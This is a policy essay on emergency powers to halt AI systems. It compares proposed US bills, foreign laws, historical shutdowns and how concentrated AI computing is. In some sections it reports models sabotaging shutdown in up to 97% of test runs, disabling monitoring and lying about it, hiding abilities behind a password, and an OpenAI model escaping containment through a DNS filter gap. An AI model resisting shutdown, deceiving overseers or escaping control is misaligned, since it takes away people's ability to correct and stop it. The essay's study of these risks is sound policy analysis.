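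The evaluators might be the most useful part of the plan in an emergency halt. In June officials learned of a possible danger from a telephone call and spent most of a day deciding what to do. Evaluators inside the company could have warned them sooner and with better evidence. The power to block training serves a different purpose, because training runs take weeks or months and officials would usually have time for a proper review. Perez observes of Amodei's earlier proposals in September that controlling the pace of development does not settle how to stop a system that is already running.

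Axios reported that David Sacks, who had defended the June order, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves. Anthropic would benefit from rules that small competitors could not afford to follow. But if the rules applied only to the largest training runs, they would mainly restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals.

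### Shutdown rules in other countries

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to be designed so that a person can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe state. Whoever oversees the system can use this power, and that may be an employee of the business using it. Article 93 separately lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply. This procedure is meant for supervising products on the market and does not guarantee a decision within hours.

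South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization is closer to the American proposals, since it provides for an "emergency shutdown" of "intelligent information services". In 2024, California's legislature passed a similar rule in SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed the bill.

Perez surveyed forty documents on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully explained how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system could run again. The EU's stop-button rule, for example, does not specify who may press the button, when they may press it, or who is responsible if nobody does.

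The two House bills would fill some of these gaps. The Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, so that investigators can find out what happened and the company can restore the model later. The FRONTIER Act sets the rules for restarting. Neither bill covers how several companies should coordinate a stop, which would matter if one developer's agents were running on another company's computers and attacking a third company.

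### Objections to a shutdown power

A mechanism that can take a widely used model offline is an obvious target for attackers. If hospitals, banks and power companies depend on a few models, a hacker who triggered a shutdown might do more damage than most faults in the models would. But AI companies can already shut off their models, as Anthropic showed in June when it cut off two in a few hours. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would receive an order and carry it out itself, so the government would not be connected to anyone's computers.

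The main new risk is a forged order. Under the American procedure for switching off mobile networks, one federal office checks that a request is genuine before contacting the phone companies. The Kill Switch Act has no such check, so the department would need to add one through its rules. Backup systems would also limit the damage from a false order. This risk is a good reason to design the mechanism carefully, but a weak reason to leave companies without a tested way to stop their own systems.

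A more serious concern is that a government could use the power to punish a company it dislikes or favour a competitor. This concern has some basis, because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic before the June order. Supporters of a statute can answer that officials have shown they will act without one, using laws with even fewer safeguards. Senator Lieberman made much the same argument for his 2010 internet bill. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

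The FRONTIER Act partly meets that standard. The Secretary must send every order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. The developer can see the evidence at a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. But a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary may run the hearing, and until the order becomes final the courts can hear only constitutional claims. A halt could therefore last 18 days, as June's did, and end before a judge had examined the evidence. A right to a quick court hearing after the first week would be a better balance, as long as the order stayed in force in the meantime.

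Officials could also easily avoid the rule that makes section 8 the exclusive power, because it applies only when they act on the basis of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could instead cite fears of foreign military use of a model, as the Commerce Department did in June, and argue that it could still use export law. The Kill Switch Act offers less protection. It allows a court challenge from the start and requires a report to Congress, but does not require the department to publish the order.

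Both bills are weakest against models with published weights. A person running a downloaded copy at home would not be a covered company under the Kill Switch Act. A FRONTIER Act order could stop a developer from publishing weights, since releasing a model for others to copy counts as deployment, but it would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the model.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a power over the largest developers is still worth having, because dangerous new abilities are likely to appear first in the models that cost most to train. Stopping such a model before its weights spread may prevent the problem altogether. To stop copies already in circulation, a government would have to act against the computers running them. Perez recommends an emergency power to order those computers interrupted, which could apply to a data centre renting chips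 to an unknown customer running a downloaded model. Neither House bill expressly includes such a power.

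## Which conditions of a fast halt AI computing meets

Nine conditions recur in the halts described so far. In the table, "live channel" means that officials could reach operators at once, and "safe stopped state" means that stopping created no serious new danger.

| Condition | US airspace, 2001 | 737 MAX, 2019 | US share trading, 2020 | US banks, 1933 | Egypt's internet, 2011 | Sichuan's mines, 2021 | Two Anthropic models, 2026 |
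|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear | Doubtful |
| Clear trigger | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
| Few operators or a chokepoint | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Live channel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Safe stopped state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
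| Willing operators | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Bearable cost | With federal aid | Yes | Yes | For a week | For five days | Yes, for the state | Yes |
| Restart conditions | Set afterwards | Set afterwards | Set in advance | Set afterwards | None | None | Negotiated |

Every halt in the table took effect, though most lacked a condition that seems essential. Roosevelt closed more than 18,000 commercial banks in 1933, far too many to be a chokepoint. His legal authority was doubtful, as was the Commerce Department's in June 2026, but the banks and Anthropic obeyed. Egypt's internet providers, Sichuan's miners and Anthropic did not want to stop. Officials in Egypt and Sichuan acted on a political decision, without an accident or measurement to cite.

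One condition can often make up for another. Most bankers in 1933 wanted to close, so it mattered less that there were thousands of them. Officials in Sichuan did not need the miners' consent because state-owned power companies could cut off their electricity. All seven halts had, at least in part, a live channel, a way of checking compliance, a tolerable stopped state and a bearable cost. Those four conditions may matter most, but seven cases cannot prove that a halt would fail without them.

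The cases also give too favourable a picture, because successful halts are easier to find than failed ones. An official who considers an order and drops it seldom leaves a record. President Herbert Hoover, who considered closing the banks but left the decision to his successor, is a rare exception. If abandoned and failed halts had live channels as often as successful ones, a live channel would not explain success.

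Some halts are also hard to classify, such as the 2010 US ban on deepwater drilling, which barely held in court but had effects that outlasted it. A court blocked the ban, and the government reissued it. Perez adds that drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

### Perez's four questions

Perez compares ways of stopping a dangerous system by asking what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator. A chemical plant is harder. Stopping it abruptly can cause an explosion or a toxic release, so trained operators have to shut it down in a fixed order. On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it, and the people who control the signals must be told.

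AI agents combine these difficulties and may also resist being stopped. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a task and then tried to shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish the task. Most became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. These tests were contrived, and in a set of more realistic scenarios the rate of resistance was about 16%. Even the lower rate is reason enough to put the off-switch out of the agent's reach.

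Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene, and a halt at any one of them is incomplete.

| Where to intervene | Who usually controls it | What a halt there may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The agent's connections to tools and services | The business using the agent | Attempts to do the same thing through another tool |
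| The server running the agent's program | That business or a cloud company | A copy of the program started elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The developer | The agent's program and its pending requests |
| The chips | The chipmaker or a regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern only who may acquire them |
| The power supply | The utility or the data centre | Anything the agent has already done elsewhere |

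Perez's framework explains the June 2026 dispute well. Everyone agreed that Anthropic could cut off the two models. The argument was over the government's authority, the evidence, and whether officials or the company should judge how dangerous the models were.

The four questions leave out some of the conditions in the first table, including whether operators are willing and when operation may resume. Perez does discuss restarting elsewhere in the study, for example with the 737 MAX. The framework also concerns systems in operation, so it is less useful for training runs. Its empirical support is limited because incidents involving true agents were rare in the database he studied, and his finding that authority is missing more often than technology depends partly on counting deepfakes as a legal problem.

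Perez finds that no AI law in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. His survey excludes electricity law, such as the Texas law that allows data centres to be disconnected in a grid emergency.

A few countries have a standing power to stop AI systems, though the United States does not. Under a Vietnamese law in force since March 2026, state agencies can require the suspension or recall of an AI system after a serious incident. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the government and no office has the job of using it.

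### How concentrated AI computing is

The 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's count held about 15% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, or little more than 1% each on average, so closing them all would leave most of the industry running. Companies make a better chokepoint than buildings, because a large cloud company can pass one order to all its data centres. Each company's exact share is harder to determine, because many developers rent their chips.

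Large training runs are easier to halt than AI computing as a whole because few operators have enough closely connected chips in one place to host them. Inference needs far fewer chips per request, so it can continue at many smaller sites.

Chip production is also concentrated in a few dozen advanced factories, according to Barnett and colleagues. Stopping those factories would limit how much computing power anyone could add, but it would not affect chips already in use, so it would slow the industry over years rather than stop it within hours.

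Barnett and colleagues also graded how ready various measures were in 2025. "High" means no technological obstacle remains, "medium" means the measure still needs significant work, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Monitor or restrict computing at a data centre | High |
| Track shipments of AI chips | High |
| Set a limit on the computing used for training | High |
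| Define which abilities make a model too dangerous | Medium |
| Decide which data centres need monitoring | Medium |
| Move AI chips into registered data centres | Medium |
| Control chips through built-in hardware | Low |
| Monitor or restrict AI tasks through software | Low |
| Monitor or restrict personal computers | Low |

A measure can have a high grade even if no government has adopted it. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, for example, but they would first need the right to enter and a list of sites to visit. Officials in Sichuan had such a list before they cut off the mines. Barnett and colleagues want countries to start tracking chips soon, because the task gets harder as the number of chips grows.

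### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

AI developers already have a live channel to their own computers, and it is getting faster. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the work models do on the company's research computers and stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The system covers all inference on OpenAI's research computers, including the output that models produce while the company trains and tests them. Stopping that output also stops reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts its weights according to the results. But OpenAI does not claim the same speed for stopping the first stage of training or the services its customers use. In June Anthropic took about four and a half hours to withdraw two models from the public.

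Control Room also stops models' output if the system itself fails. Railways adopted the same principle long ago. Perez quotes an 1898 rule book from London's Metropolitan Railway, whose staff placed small explosive charges on the rails to warn drivers of danger. A driver who heard one explode but then saw no signal had to assume the line was unsafe. Applying this rule to AI hardware remains a proposal. Some researchers have suggested chips that would work only while a regulator or manufacturer kept renewing their permission.

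An incident on 20 September shows why OpenAI wanted a better shutdown switch. An internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the domain name system filters and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

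That took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes in total. If a 35-second switch had worked as soon as the employee acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes. Noticing the problem would have taken nearly all of that time. An even faster switch would therefore save little more time, but better monitoring could shorten such an incident further.

A fast switch also has to reject false commands. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A system that halts every job in half a minute needs a better check than a display name, and that check has to work just as quickly.

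### Deciding that there is an emergency

A clear trigger is probably the condition that AI computing is furthest from meeting. A stock exchange has a single number to watch, but officials facing a dangerous AI system may not understand the threat.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council, who had to recommend a response to the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attacker was China, a terrorist group or an AI system acting on its own, so above all they wanted to find out quickly who was responsible.

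An exercise cannot show what real officials would do, and its designers had already decided how far the attack had spread. But the difficulty is realistic. In July, OpenAI took four days to work out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in a far smaller attack.

A government could order a halt that makes sense whoever is responsible for the attack, as the FAA did in 2001 when it ordered every aircraft to land without knowing which ones were dangerous. This would be riskier with AI, because if a foreign government were behind the attack, a general halt might switch off the systems that defenders were using against it.

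The inequality used earlier for aircraft can include this risk. Let *q* be the probability that an AI system within reach of the order is responsible, *h* the harm a halt would prevent in that case, and *c* the ordinary cost of the halt. Let *d* be the extra harm from losing AI defences if the attacker is someone else. A halt is worthwhile when *q* × *h* is greater than *c* + (1 − *q*) × *d*. If *h* is 10, *c* is 1 and *d* is zero, officials should act once *q* exceeds 10%. If *d* is 2, the threshold rises to 25%. Exempting defensive systems would lower *d* and let officials act on weaker evidence, but someone would have to draw up the exemptions in advance.

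A legal trigger is also hard to write because "loss of control" has no agreed definition, according to a review by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the research organisation Apollo Research. Only some definitions require that humans have no clear way to regain control. One US Senate bill would count as loss of control any system that pursues goals its operators did not intend or that departs from its instructions in an unpredictable and harmful way. Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions could lead to false alarms and make people sceptical of real ones.

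They propose three degrees of severity for loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The trigger for a national halt should clearly target bounded loss of control. Deviations will be too common to justify a halt, and by the time anyone could confirm strict loss of control, an order would be useless. But a bounded event may look like a deviation in its first few hours.

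The evidence may also be unreliable in a way that share prices are not, because a model can hide its abilities or actions. Perez cites tests in which models disabled their own monitoring and denied it when asked. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password. A halt triggered automatically by test results could therefore miss the models that most need stopping. Physical measurements, such as unexpected network traffic or electricity use, are harder for a model to fake, but they reveal less about what it is doing.

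*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different measures for accidents and for hostile systems. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can follow, it recommends automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges and in nuclear reactors. For a system deliberately working against human control, it recommends a planned series of stronger measures, each of which someone must authorise. The division is sensible because a hostile system might learn to avoid a fixed threshold. But it requires officials to tell an accident from an attack, which RAND's participants found they most needed to do. In practice, automatic measures would have to come first, at least within a single company or data centre, because they are easy to reverse.

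### What a stopped system leaves behind

Stopping a training run is safe and loses little work. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything they need to continue the run. If they save one every hour, a sudden halt destroys at most an hour's work, or about 0.05% of a 90-day run. Leaving the chips idle is expensive for the company but doesn't harm the public.

Stopping inference could be much more disruptive. Hospitals, banks and software companies increasingly build AI models into their work, and their customers may not know it. In June most of Fable's users could switch to another model, but a halt of every frontier model would leave them with no frontier model to switch to. Perez recommends that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to maintain a minimum service if AI fails, such as sorting patients by urgency or approving payments. He found no existing law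 that requires this.

An agent can also leave a task half finished when it is halted. It may have sent an order but not the payment, or scheduled an action that another computer will carry out later. Shutting down one part of a system can leave the whole unsafe, as it did in a railway disaster that Perez recounts. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train for the night above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. After a fire in the locomotive, firefighters shut down the engine, which had been maintaining the pressure in the air brakes. The brakes slowly released, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

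Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, so governments should protect food, medicine and electricity supplies in advance. This is one of the more practical suggestions in the debate, since such preparations would also help in a storm or a cyberattack. They matter little for a halt of training, which the public might hardly notice, but a great deal for a halt of inference and for his most extreme measures, which include shutting down power systems.

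### Willing companies and hidden halts

AI developers have stopped their own work several times in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. TechSpot describes this as a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, during which OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold. The September pause was broader, covering training, testing and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives 1 October as its end date.

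These pauses show that a leading developer can withstand a stop of a week or two and will sometimes choose one. They are weaker evidence that it would welcome an outside order, because OpenAI chose the dates, scope and conditions itself. Perez reports that when the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached a critical level of cyberattack ability, it paused only the internal work that did not meet stricter security controls, and development continued.

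Competition makes companies less willing to stop alone, because a rival may keep going. An order covering every developer would remove that fear, much as the national bank closure in 1933 protected banks from losing customers to one that stayed open. Companies that try to agree on a pause face legal risk. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's support for Amodei's call to slow development helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

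Outsiders can easily see when a public model goes offline, but they can rarely see whether a company has stopped a training run. According to Perez, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had undone part of a model's training in February and frozen some of its training environments in April, neither of which it had announced at the time. If outsiders can miss a real halt, they can also miss that a company has falsely claimed to halt. They could tell from a building's cooling equipment that its power had been cut, but an order that stopped training and allowed inference might leave the same chips running just as hot.

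People inside the company could check more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work on the company's premises to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. In an emergency, such assessors could also confirm that a run had stopped. But the arrangement is a pilot, and OpenAI could presumably end it. A government that relied on these assessors would need a law giving them the right to stay and to report what they saw.

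### When it would be safe to restart

OpenAI set two conditions for ending its September pause. It had to confirm that its fixes worked and run more tests in which people tried to break them. It also abandoned the model that had reached the outside chatbot and planned to train a new one from scratch. A government could write similar conditions into an order, as the FAA did when it required changes to each 737 MAX.

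OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, as other dangerous industries already do. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make a safety case for an AI model as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because new abilities can appear as models become more capable. A regulator would therefore have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, which was also the hardest part of reopening the banks.

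A hostile system would make restarting harder still. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing such a system from removing the threat, and warns that a contained system might have left dormant copies on other machines. Those copies could start again if officials lifted the halt too early. Nobody can easily prove that no copy of a file exists, whereas engineers can inspect every grounded aircraft of a given type.

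### When a model spreads beyond data centres

Everything so far assumes that officials can find where the AI system is running. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system once it had spread to personal computers, but they list some possible steps in an appendix on emergencies.

Investigators would first have to find the machines, for instance by tracing their internet addresses or recognising text the system had written. To stop the system from spreading, cloud companies and online banks could check that each customer was a real person. In case those steps fail, Barnett and colleagues suggest researching much more drastic ones, such as cyber weapons or electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics over a wide area. These would do enormous damage and might still miss some copies.

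The size of the largest models offers some protection. A powerful gaming computer has roughly 32 gigabytes of memory on its graphics card, so a one-terabyte model would need at least 32 such computers just to hold its weights. The computers would have to exchange data over home internet connections, which would make the model very slow. Smaller models do not have this problem, and developers keep finding ways to make models smaller. A stolen frontier model could also run on rented servers in another country.

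The effort to clean up computers infected by the Conficker worm gives some idea of what a response would involve. The worm, a program that copied itself between computers, began to spread in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet providers and the organisations that register internet names worked together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant who said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Voluntary cooperation was enough against a fairly simple program, but a system that adapted to each countermeasure would be much harder to contain that way.

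### A worked example: stopping large training runs in one country

Suppose a government has a valid law and a clear reason to stop all large training runs for 24 hours while allowing inference to continue. The country has 60% of the world's AI computing power. Its five largest operators hold 70% of the national total, the next twenty hold 20%, and many small ones hold the remaining 10%. These shares are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

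| Time | What happens | National computing power reached | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | An official signs the order | 0% | 100% |
| 1:00 | The five largest operators have received the order and confirmed that it is genuine | 70% | 30% |
| 2:00 | They have saved checkpoints, stopped their own runs and begun contacting customers | 70% | 30% |
| 6:00 | The next twenty operators have received the order | 90% | 10% |
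| 24:00 | Inspectors have visited some of the sites that did not reply | Slightly over 90% | Just under 10% |

Five telephone calls therefore reach 70% of the country's computing power within an hour, but only 42% of the world's (0.6 × 0.7). After six hours the order has reached 54% of the world's computing power. Small domestic operators hold another 6%, and other countries hold the remaining 40%. The 42% figure depends heavily on the share assumed for the five largest operators. It would be 30% if they held half the national total, and 51% if they held 85%.

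Some chips may also keep training models after the government reaches their operator. Suppose the five companies use half their chips themselves and rent out the rest. After two hours they can vouch only for the chips they use, which are 35% of the national total. For the 35% they rent out, they have to ask customers what they are running or guess from chip and network use. If a tenth of those customers wrongly described large training runs as inference, 3.5% of the country's computing power would escape the order.

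The small operators matter less than their 10% share suggests. Few of them could have tens of thousands of closely connected chips, so most could not host a large training run. The 40% abroad is a bigger problem. A company with data centres in two countries could copy a ten-terabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit connection in about two and a quarter hours and continue the run in the other country. To prevent this, the order would have to bind the company wherever it operates and forbid it to move checkpoints, but foreign developers could still continue their own runs.

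The halt delays each developer by about a day, or roughly 1% of a 90-day run. With a delay that short, the government can be wrong once or twice without doing much harm. But by the end of the day it has to lift the order or extend it, and a short extension may not be enough. If the danger comes from what the finished model will be able to do, waiting another day will not reduce it. Officials will need to tell developers what to change or prove before they can continue.
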